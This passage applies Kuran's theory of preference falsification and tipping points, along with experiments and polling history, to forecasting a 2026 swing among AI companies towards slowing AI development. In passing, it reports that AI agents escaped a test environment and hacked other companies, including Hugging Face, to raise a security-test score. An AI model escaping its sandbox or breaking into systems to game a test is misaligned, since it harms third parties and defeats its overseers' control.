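In the first four versions the model was right about 23 of the 24 societies, or 96%. The exception was the society with a tipping point of 23% that kept to blue. The journal version, *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, reports the same percentage. The researchers had fitted γ to the data, which makes a good match easier to get, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the versions and used it to predict the others.

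This is good evidence against the idea that tipping is unpredictable in principle. An observer who knows what people want and what they stand to lose can sometimes predict whether a society will tip.

The other five versions are less encouraging for a forecaster. Their tipping point was the same as in the baseline, where no society changed, yet 16 of the 30 societies changed. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to a rise in γ, which they estimate was 345% higher after the poll than in the baseline. They could estimate the rise only after seeing what the students did. In each of two versions, three societies changed and three did not, although all six started under the same rules.

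The baseline result is also awkward for Kuran's argument. The participants knew how preferences were changing, so they cannot have believed for long that most people still wanted blue, yet they kept choosing it. A society can therefore stay calm even when no one is misled about what others want. Concealment may still make matters worse. Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, describe an experiment by Smerdon and others in which bad norms were more likely to persist when people were unsure of one another's preferences and the pressure to conform was strong.

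When members set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, even though a lower one would have helped them escape from blue. Some seem to have done so to avoid losses during a messy transition, and those who had just lost money through a mismatch were particularly likely to raise it. A measurement of the tipping point taken at the start would soon have been out of date.

### A quarter of the group

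*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler task in which nobody had a private preference to hide. Its 194 participants, recruited online, played in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

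The researchers then added people working for them who always used a different name. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25% of members, the old name survived, and on average 6% of the ordinary members were using the new one by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most ordinary members switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one matched pair of groups, one extra person made the difference. In a group of 24, for example, five people are 21% and six are 25%.

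Centola and colleagues warn against taking 25% as a number to look for in real societies. Their model assumes that people choose the name that would have worked best in their recent encounters, so the critical share depends on how many encounters they remember. The longer their memory, the larger the minority has to be. The researchers estimated the length of memory (about 12 encounters) from the behaviour of the same ten groups, so the close fit between model and results is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been. Over fewer than 100 interactions, the critical share could fall anywhere between 20% and 30%, but it narrows towards 24.3% in larger populations and over longer periods.

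A country has plenty of people, but a revolt may not last long enough for the averages to settle. Rebels also face worse than losing a small payment.

### Knowing the date as well

These two experiments tested whether a group changes. Duffy and Lafky also studied when it changes, in an experiment based on Kuran's idea of preference falsification. They ran 24 groups of 12 students, each of which played two games of 20 periods. Everyone preferred X at first. In half of the groups, exactly one more person began to prefer Y in each period, and in the other half this happened with a probability of 75%. The computer told the students how many people had chosen X and Y, but not how many preferred each.

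A student whose choice matched their preference earned $9 times the share of the group making the same choice. A student who chose against their preference earned $3 or $6.43 times that share, depending on the group. The pressure to conform was higher in the $6.43 groups, because students lost less by going against their preference.

Suppose that four of the 12 students now prefer Y and the lower figure is $3. If all four choose Y, each earns $9 × 4/12 = $3. Any one who went back to X would join eight others and earn $3 × 9/12 = $2.25, so none of them gains by going back. Three would not be enough, because each would earn $2.25 by choosing Y and $2.50 by going back. When the lower figure is $6.43, six students are needed.

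The same reasoning shows when the last people who prefer X should give up. In the groups where preferences changed on schedule, open disagreement could begin in period 5 and would end by period 10 if the pressure to conform was low. If the pressure was high, disagreement could not begin until period 7 and would end by period 8.

But a student who chooses Y alone earns only 75 cents, compared with at least $3 for going along with everyone else. If no student expects others to choose Y, the whole group can go on choosing X until the game ends. A forecaster who knew everyone's preferences perfectly could therefore work out the earliest possible date for a change, but not whether it would come.

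In practice most groups did change, and Duffy and Lafky found that the timing depended mainly on when the majority came to prefer Y. A forecaster who could see private preferences could therefore have estimated roughly when a group would change. High pressure to conform delayed the start of the change but made it quick once it began, and in a few high-pressure groups people kept choosing X even after everyone preferred Y. There was thus least warning under the conditions most like a dictatorship, as Kuran would expect.

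None of these experiments can resolve Kurzman's doubt that people have settled thresholds before a crisis begins, because the experimenters created the preferences and the rules of the game never changed. Andreoni and colleagues did find that the people who chose green early tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform, which suggests that going first depends partly on lasting traits. However, they measured these attitudes after the game, so playing it might have affected the answers.

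### Polls for officials only

*Now out of Never* cites two communist governments that surveyed their citizens and kept the results to themselves. The Czechoslovak government produced a bulletin of poll results, and every issue carried a reminder to researchers that it was not meant for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". In East Germany, the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig surveyed young people's opinions. Its director, Walter Friedrich, compiled some of the results into tables and handed them out at a conference in February 1991, fifteen months after the Berlin Wall opened.

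These surveys avoid one weakness of memoirs, because the people who answered did not know the regime would fall. But Friedrich chose which tables to compile only after it fell. Young people answering questions from a state institute also had a reason to sound loyal, so the support they reported is probably too high.

A fall in support from one year to the next is more informative than the level of support, but a pollster cannot easily tell whether people have become more discontented or less afraid to say so. The difference may not matter much to a government, since either change brings a society closer to revolt in Kuran's model.

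Suppose an analyst in the spring of 1989 had read everything in both countries and found that loyalty was collapsing. The analyst could reasonably have concluded that the regimes were in more danger than in 1980, which most foreign governments did not know, but could not have reliably predicted the month in which they would fall.

The analyst would also have needed to know what would happen to protesters. In Leipzig on 9 October, that depended on what the armed men in the streets would do, which no survey of young people could have shown.

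The opinions might not have lasted either. *Now out of Never* refers to Kuran's argument that when people hide what they think, this distorts public debate, which affects what people come to want in private. A survey taken under censorship records the opinions of people who have mostly heard one side. Some of them will think differently after a few weeks of hearing their neighbours speak freely.

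Even a very confident analyst would have struggled to predict the date. Suppose the surveys justified a 50% chance of revolution within a year, far above the 11% a year that the Political Instability Task Force's model implied for the countries at highest risk. If the risk were the same every month, a forecast that named the first month would have about a 6% chance of being right.

Some of the discontent in Eastern Europe was publicly known. In 1983 the magazine *Public Opinion* published an article by Henry Hart, subtitled "If East Europeans Could Vote", which drew on surveys covering Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria. Communist governments ruled all five countries for another six years, so a reader who took the article as a sign of imminent trouble would have expected it years too early.

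News from abroad was a better guide to timing. The Prague demonstrations that brought down the Czechoslovak government began on 17 November 1989, eight days after the Berlin Wall opened. A newspaper reader on 10 November had better reason to expect a revolt in Czechoslovakia within weeks than the most careful reader of the secret bulletin had in the spring, but there was hardly any time left to use the forecast.

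### If the bulletin had been public

A government has reason to hide bad poll results because they are embarrassing and, under Kuran's model, because publishing them could start a revolution, as he warned in 1989. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event it forecasts.

In Kuran's example of a society with a tipping point of 0.2, nobody openly opposes the government. Suppose a reputable polling institute announces that some share of the country sides with the opposition, and everyone believes it and expects everyone else to believe it. The announced share then becomes the expected opposition share, Se.

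| Announced opposition share | What people do | Where the opposition ends up | Is the announcement borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody joins | 0 | Yes |
| 10% | Fewer than 10% join, so expectations fall | 0 | No, it was too high |
| 20% | Exactly 20% join | 20%, until anything disturbs it | Yes, but only just |
| 30% | More than 30% join, so expectations rise | 100% | No, it was too low |
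| 100% | Everyone joins | 100% | Yes |

The announcement of 30% is false on the day it appears, because nobody has joined the opposition yet, but it then sets off the revolution. Critics will soon be able to say that the institute badly underestimated the opposition.

The forecasts of no revolt and of total revolt would each come true if people believed them. An institute that knew everything about this society, including each citizen's private preference, could publish either and be right. More research would not show which was correct, because the outcome would depend on which one the institute published.

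Pollsters would normally measure private preferences, however, and people may know that others are discontented without expecting them to act. The students in the baseline version of the colour experiment were in this position. In the versions with a poll or public information, Andreoni and colleagues count nine societies out of 12 that changed, while VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary of the later journal paper, reports ten. Either way, publishing people's preferences made a large difference, although it added little to what the students could have worked out for themselves. It may have worked because each student now knew that all the others had seen the same result.

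Publishing information can also discourage people. When the students received instant news of one another's choices, they tried to start a change less often than in the baseline. The researchers suggest that would-be instigators quickly learned from the news that most people were still choosing blue. A government can use this effect by publishing polls in which frightened people say they are content, which lowers everyone's estimate of the opposition.

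An announcement works as it does in the table only if people believe it. Citizens have good reason to doubt an opposition leader who says the whole country is behind him, because he would say so whether or not it was true. Kuran describes how Khomeini overcame this doubt by organising strikes and demonstrations, which let people see the opposition for themselves. Khomeini also told his followers not to fire on the Shah's soldiers, and insisted that the soldiers were on the crowds' side. A poll that embarrassed the government would be more believable if the government itself had published it, but it has little reason to do that.

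Visible protest does not always persuade enough people to join. Soon after the Iranian revolution the Mojahedin, a left-wing party, organised strikes and demonstrations against the new Islamic government, hoping to set off another uprising. The government survived and began a campaign of repression. The Mojahedin may have misjudged how many people would follow them, or the new rulers, who had just seen how fast a regime could fall, may have been quicker to use force than the Shah.

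### When a public forecast can still be right

A public forecast of human behaviour can be correct even though people react to it, provided the forecaster knows how they will react and allows for it in advance. Two papers published in 1954 showed this. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner or towards the underdog. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about the prediction of social events more generally.

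Suppose that a country has a 60% chance of revolution this year if nobody publishes a forecast. The government reads any published forecast and takes precautions in proportion to it, such as raising wages or moving troops. Let the chance of revolution after a public forecast of P be

A(P) = 0.6 − 0.5P

Suppose a revolution has a 60% chance if no forecast is published, and the government's precautions lower that chance by half a point for each point in a published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30% and the forecast is wrong. A public forecast of 40% is correct, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The forecaster has to publish a number that differs from the private estimate, but that number is honest because it describes what will happen after publication.

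A forecast that equals the outcome it produces is called a fixed point. One always exists if the outcome does not jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Both are measured from 0 to 1, so the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast when the forecast is 0, or higher when it is 1. Without jumps, a graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken line, so it must pass through a point where the two are equal.

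Governments sometimes react abruptly. Suppose that this one ignores any published forecast below 50% and declares martial law at 50% or above, which cuts the chance of revolution from 60% to 10%. Every published forecast below 50% is then too low, because the chance is still 60%, and every one of 50% or more is too high. A forecast of 60% would be correct if the forecaster kept it private, but any forecast they publish will be wrong.

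Kuran's society with a tipping point of 0.2 presents the opposite difficulty, because it has three fixed points, at 0%, 20% and 100%. The results of 1954 guarantee at least one correct public forecast, but there may be several when people join because they expect others to join. A forecaster who publishes one of them then helps to choose the outcome.

The forecaster also has to know in advance how people will react to the forecast. Election pollsters could learn something about this by comparing races where they published a forecast with similar races where they did not. Revolutions are too rare for such comparisons. To know how citizens would respond to an announcement of 30%, a forecaster would have to know how many of them had thresholds of 30% or less, which is the hidden information that made the forecast difficult.

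A forecaster who wants to find out whether revolutions are foreseeable, and does not need to warn anyone, can avoid the effects of publication by sealing a written forecast until the year is over. The Leipzig tables came fairly close to this, since the answers were on paper before the revolution and reached outside researchers only afterwards. But the tables recorded opinions, and they would be a better test of Kuran's claim if someone at the institute had also written down, in the summer of 1989, a prediction of when the government would fall.

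## Forecasting a sudden swing in support for restraining AI

In 2026 many of the people who build advanced AI began to say publicly that its development might have to slow down. Forecasters had thought even a short voluntary pause was unlikely, and by the end of July journalists were calling the change a tipping point. Kuran's argument about thresholds applies wherever people watch one another before taking a public stand, so it applies here even though no government fell and the change was not a revolution by his definition. Forecasters can try out the argument on this case before they know the outcome.

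### From a dropped pledge to a delayed model

In January Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a long essay on AI's dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had ruled out doing much about them because others would go ahead regardless. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

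Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, warning that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight (recursive self-improvement). In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that earlier measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible".

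Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that on 14 July The Economist reported a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body to test the most advanced models. A week later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment. The agents had hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a better score on a security test.

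On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it.

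On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*.

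Others resisted. Three days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), but the same day he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

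On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

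Their competitors kept releasing models. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. In early December the speed limit was still a proposal, and the companies had slowed much less than their leaders' statements might suggest.

### What forecasters had expected

People had been forecasting some forms of AI restraint for years. In March 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether any of three leading labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) would announce a safety pause on all its large training runs by the end of 2025. Another Metaculus question, open since 2023, asked whether three or more leading labs would jointly commit to limiting what their AI could do. People bet play money on similar questions on Manifold. On Kalshi, an American exchange,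 people could bet real money on whether any of four labs would pause research for safety reasons before 2027.

| Date of forecast | Where | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus | A leading lab announces a pause on all large training runs | End of 2025 | 4% |
| February 2025 | Manifold | OpenAI voluntarily pauses research on capabilities | End of 2026 | 16% |
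| June 2025 | Metaculus | A leading lab announces a pause on all large training runs | End of 2025 | 2.5% |
| June 2025 | Metaculus | Three or more labs jointly commit to constraining their AI | End of 2025 | 10% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | The head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on AI autonomy | End of 2026 | 22% |
| May 2026 | Manifold | A very large technology company pauses or limits AI development over safety | End of 2026 | 25% |
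| 8 June 2026 | Solflare, showing Kalshi's price | One of four labs pauses any AI training or development for safety reasons | End of 2026 | 13% |

These questions were about pauses and commitments, which are easier to define. None was about whether more than a thousand employees would ask for a way to slow down, or whether rival chief executives would agree that one was needed.

The Metaculus forecast on training runs fell from 4% to 2.5%, and then to 0.1% in October 2025. Much of the fall happened because less time was left for a pause to occur. A forecaster who thought the risk was a steady 4% a year would have said about 2% in June and less than 1% in October. A reader who saw only the falling forecast might have mistaken this effect for a pause becoming less plausible.

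The Kalshi contract's terms were the easiest to meet. Under the rules in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it paid if any of the four labs paused training or development of any model for safety reasons. Axios reported that Altman had said by 30 July that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. If that met the terms, an event the market gave a 13% chance on 8 June happened within eight weeks. Anthropic's delay in November may also have met them.

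Under the terms of one Manifold market, a delayed product release counted if a very large company gave safety as the main reason. Zuckerberg, who doubted that the industry needed to slow down, said that Meta had held back a model over safety and security concerns. That delay may have met the terms.

One surprise does not show that a price of 13% was wrong. The price is also weak evidence of what informed people thought. ClearMarket's contract *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* stood at 10% on 3 June, when people had traded only about $5,000 in it, including $4 in the previous day. It rose to 13% within five days, during which Anthropic called for a way to pause. Traders may have been reacting to that news, but one small bet could also have raised the price that much.

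*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, describes a future in which the United States makes only good choices about AI. Its authors had also estimated the chance of a coordinated slowdown before the letter, putting something like their plan at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an August interview. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, raised his estimates for the better outcomes after reading the letter. He published the old and new numbers together and said he was also responding to other evidence from the previous two months.

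### Hidden views, changed minds or commercial advantage

Kuran would explain such a swing by saying that many AI researchers had long wanted restraint but had kept quiet until they saw that others wanted it too. Some evidence fits this. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, had argued that a short public statement could help people see how many experts were worried.

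In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz wrote that the letter gave him more hope, partly because it showed that such a letter could get so much support. Kuran's citizens react to a crowd in much the same way. If other people in the industry drew the same conclusion as Mowshowitz, they came to expect a larger share of people to join the opposition.

But support did not spread quickly after publication. When Mowshowitz wrote about the letter the next day, it had 1,224 signers, 90 more than at launch. A cascade should have brought in far more. However, the organisers had collected most of the names before publication, and Bloomberg reported that the letter was already circulating by then. People who expect a thousand colleagues to sign with them do not have to go first. Much of the cascade may therefore have happened in private.

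The letter was also easy to sign. It did not use the words "pause" or "slowdown", and signers did not have to say how great they thought the danger was or whether the time to act had come. One OpenAI employee called it the first such letter he found meaningfully reasonable. He had probably not been hiding support for the earlier letters. In Michaeli and Spiro's terms, moderates spoke up because they could dissent mildly, and they would have said nothing if their only option had been to demand a halt.

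Some people may also have changed their minds. Amodei says he did, citing the Hugging Face incident and the faster pace of AI research since the summer. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about making powerful ones safe. He says researchers can learn a great deal about this from current models. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned the details of the incident.

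The order of events limits how much the incident can explain. In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to pause, and Hassabis's plan appeared a week before OpenAI's disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own earlier research on recursive self-improvement. The signers wrote about automated AI research and did not mention the hacking. OpenAI's disclosure came seven days before the letter, so the organisers may have started drafting the letter before they knew of the incident. The incident may still have persuaded many people to sign, and it was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for going further in September.

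Amodei's two accounts also suggest different reasons for his shift. In June he wrote that stronger measures had not seemed possible, which suggests that his expectations about other people had changed. In September he wrote that he had become convinced that more prudence was needed, which suggests that his own view had changed. Both could be true, but he wrote both accounts after his position had started to shift, and people often misremember their earlier opinions.

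A sceptic could say instead that the companies were protecting their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to UA.News, the company raised $81.3 billion in its share sale on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's next essay. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argued that if the leading labs were regulated, companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep others out.

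The signatures partly fit this view. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. But a company founded by people worried about AI would have more employees willing to sign whether or not it was ahead.

Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the sceptics, because it set the company back. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued, and a company about to ask Congress for a law may think the added credibility worth a six-week delay.

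The theory that companies were seeking an advantage is also hard to refute. A leading company can support a slowdown to protect its lead, a company that is behind can support one to catch up, and either can oppose one out of self-interest. To be useful, the theory has to predict which companies will support which rules.

Evidence from before the letter would separate the explanations better than interviews now:

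| Evidence | If people had been hiding their views | If the incidents changed minds | If companies saw an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers' private messages from 2025 | Already in favour of slowing down | Doubtful or opposed | Support that depended on how their company was doing |
| Anonymous staff surveys before and after 21 July | High support both times | A sharp rise | Little change, even as executives' statements changed |
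| Order of events | Support grows after others show theirs | Support grows after an incident, including among people who know little of their colleagues' views | Support follows a new lead, a share sale or a proposed law |
| Behaviour when slowing becomes costly | Former doubters keep up their support, as long as others do | Support weakens if months pass without another incident | Support ends when the rules start to hurt the company |

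An anonymous survey would be especially useful if it asked employees what they thought their colleagues wanted as well as what they wanted themselves. If employees had guessed correctly in early 2026 that many of their colleagues favoured a slowdown, something other than ignorance must have kept them quiet, such as fear of losing their jobs or a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing.

On the public record, a change of mind explains Amodei's move in September better than a hidden opinion does, because he gave dated reasons and had publicly argued against a pause. Most of the other signers have no comparable record. Some were clearly worried before the incident, and the cautious wording probably explains a good part of the number of signatures.

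### How AI companies differ from dictatorships

For years, people worried about AI had been publishing petitions and then going back to work, which East Germans could not do with a petition against their government. The AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2025 that more than 50,000 people had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. After Amodei's essay in September, Musk reposted a warning he had written in 2023.

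Pollsters could also ask the public openly. In a survey reported with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, neither Trump voters nor Harris voters gave majority support to fast development with minimal regulation on any issue tested. The survey's sponsors want more control over AI, and their wording of the choice may have favoured that view. Still, an American who wanted AI regulated had little reason to lie to a pollster about it.

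A researcher who criticised the lab they worked for risked their career and perhaps valuable shares, but not prison. This kind of pressure can silence many people without hiding general opinion. An observer in 2025 could have known that worry about AI was widespread among researchers without knowing how many would sign a statement while they still worked at a lab.

In Kuran's revolutions, people join the opposition against their rulers, but here some of those in the rulers' position joined too, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Employees who sign a statement their employer supports are not defying the employer, and a few may have signed to please it. If so, preference falsification made support for restraint look greater than it was.

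Restraining AI also depends on far fewer people than a revolution does. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and the US and Chinese governments could do the most to constrain them. Macy and Evtushenko found that the outcome in a small group depends heavily on who happens to be in it. Forecasters may therefore learn more by studying Zuckerberg, Trump and the leaders of Google than by estimating the average opinion of 26,000 employees.

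### Statements and restraint

Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them slowed down but each gains by being the only one that doesn't. Support for restraint can therefore spread without any company slowing down.

Suppose two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both will race even if both sincerely announce that they want to slow down.

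Now suppose a lab racing alone also loses 2 points, because customers and researchers leave it for the more careful one. It then gets 2 instead of 4, so it prefers to slow down if the other does. If both race, neither is singled out for blame, and neither gains by stopping alone. There are now two equilibria, like Kuran's calm and revolutionary ones, and a change in what each lab expects of the other can move them between the two.

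A law could also change the first situation. If the government fined a lab 2 points for racing, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting legislation, saying that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Labs that slowed down alone may also lose less of their lead than the companies think. A researcher in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. If so, American labs that slowed down would also slow the Chinese labs.

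A forecaster should therefore estimate the chances of public statements, pauses by companies and binding laws separately. A high chance of one is fairly weak evidence about the others. By December 2026 there had been many statements, a few short pauses and no American law limiting the speed of AI development.

### Potential and date

Kuran's argument suggests a similar distinction between how ready a society is for a swing and when the swing will come. A forecaster can learn about readiness from surveys, the risks of speaking up, and how much people know about one another's views. Timing depends on triggers as well as readiness. A forecast of "a swing in 2027" combines the two, so if no swing comes that year, nobody can tell whether the forecaster was wrong about readiness or only about timing.

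Suppose a forecaster thinks a society is equally likely to be primed for a swing towards restraining AI or not. If it is primed, the chance of a swing is 40% a year. If it is not, the chance is 2%. The chance in the first year is then

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21

or 21%. Suppose that the year passes quietly. A primed society had a 60% chance of staying quiet and an unprimed one had a 98% chance, so the quiet year is evidence that the society is not primed. The probability that it is primed falls to

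(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.38

The chance of a swing in the second year is therefore 0.38 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.02, or about 16%. The same calculation gives the later years:

| Year | Chance that the society is primed, if nothing has happened yet | Chance of a swing this year, if nothing has happened yet | Chance of a swing by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21% | 21% |
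| 2 | 38% | 16% | 34% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 42% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% | 47% |
| 5 | 12% | 7% | 51% |

If no swing comes in the first year, the yearly chance of one falls from 21% to 16%. This is a modest correction, though people who expected a swing that year may feel refuted, and their critics will probably agree. Even after four quiet years, the chance of a swing in the next year is more than three times what it would be in a society known to be unprimed.

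The length of the window matters just as much. In this example the chance of a swing is about 2% in the first month, 21% in the first year and 51% within five years. All three numbers describe the same belief, but a reader given only one of them could conclude that a swing won't happen or that it probably will, depending on the window. The Kalshi price of 13% covered the 207 days from 8 June to the end of 2026, equivalent to about 22% a year if the risk was the same every day.

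Better information about people's private views would improve the forecast only modestly. Suppose an anonymous staff survey finds strong support for a slowdown, and such a result is three times as likely in a primed society as in an unprimed one. The chance that the society is primed then rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a swing in the next year rises from 21% to about 31%. Even if the forecaster were certain that the society was primed, the chance of a swing would be only 40%.

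The table is based on the assumption that a society never changes from one type to the other, but private opinion may shift during a year when public statements do not. Suppose that during the first year one in five unprimed societies becomes primed, as AI systems improve and researchers grow more worried. After a quiet first year, the chance that the society is primed is then back to 50%, and the chance of a swing in the second year is 21% again. A forecaster who lowers the estimated chance of a swing after every quiet year should therefore check whether the underlying conditions have stayed the same.

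A trigger can justify a larger change to a forecast for a short period. On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, someone who thought the industry was primed had good reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a public call for restraint within the next month. That person could not have known in May that the disclosure would come in July.

### Swings back

Support for restraint can also collapse, and the timing of a collapse is no easier to predict. Opponents of restraint now have more reason to keep quiet, as the losing side does after the revolutions Kuran describes. An engineer at a lab whose chief executive has called for a slowdown may hesitate to say that a slowdown would be a mistake.

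The broad agreement of 2026 may also hide differences that could emerge as soon as somebody proposes a rule. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" in the letter could mean escaped agents to its readers and human extinction to its signers. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let more people sign.

Supporters of restraining AI already disagree about what to do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Both count as supporters of restraint in a headline, but a bill that satisfied one might well lose the other's support.

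Anthropic's decision in February shows how hard it is to recognise such a swing even when it happens. The company dropped a promise to pause and, a little over three months later, called for a worldwide way to pause. Its private view of restraint may not have changed at all, even though an observer could see two reversals. A company that fears falling behind has the same reason to abandon a promise that binds only itself and to ask for one that binds everybody.

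The same arithmetic applies to the collapse of support after a swing. Suppose a swing towards restraint has taken place, and the new support is equally likely to be fragile, with a 40% chance of collapsing each year, or solid, with a 2% chance. The chance of collapse in the first year is again 21%, and if that year passes without a collapse, the chance for the next year again falls to 16%. When both sets of numbers are combined, the chance of a swing within five years is 51%. Someone planning legislation needs the chance that a swing has happened and still has support at the end of the fifth year, which is only about 32%, leaving aside second swings.

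Support for restraining AI could collapse for many reasons. A Chinese lab might take the lead, or two years might pass without a serious incident. A market fall blamed on an AI slowdown could also quickly turn voters against restraint. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI and that a record third of the country's wealth was in those shares. The timing of each event is unknown, and any of them might instead lead people to demand more control.

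### Guards against hindsight

Whether or not Congress passes a speed limit in 2027, the outcome will soon look obvious. Historians will be able to explain its passage by citing the Hugging Face incident, the polls and the support of rival chief executives, or its absence by citing competition with China, Trump's vow and the money invested in AI. Both sets of reasons are already available, so a forecaster can list them now, say which seems stronger, and assign a probability to the outcome. Anyone who later finds one list overwhelming can then check how it seemed beforehand.

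A forecaster's reasons are worth writing down because a numerical forecast alone does not show what the forecaster got wrong. Two days after the letter, a supporter of rapid AI progress explained in Faster, Please's *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* why he had doubted that governments would delay it much. His reasons included the failure to regulate social media, political polarisation and competition with China. If a slowdown comes, he can check which of these obstacles gave way. The list would be better evidence if he had published it before the letter, but he wrote it before anyone knew whether a slowdown would follow.

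The wording of a question matters too. OpenAI's pause in July seems to meet Kalshi's terms but probably not those of the Metaculus question, which required a lab to announce that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size. Unless the terms are fixed in advance, people can dispute whether almost any delay or pause fulfills a prediction of "a pause". Published measurements would also help. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in the autumn OpenAI released figures on how well its base models predict text and suggested that others do the same, so that people could track the pace of progress.

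A forecaster should also record the date of every estimate. The same Metaculus question stood at 4%, 2.5% and 0.1% within one year, so anyone quoting it later could pick whichever figure made forecasters look wise or foolish. Kokotajlo prevents this for his own forecasts by showing old and new estimates side by side.

Dated statements can mislead if people choose them after the event. Musk's 2023 post is better evidence than his memory, because he could not have adjusted it to fit 2026. But he picked it out of years of posts once the alarm had become respectable, and he ran an AI company in the meantime. Anyone judging his foresight would also have to read his other posts.

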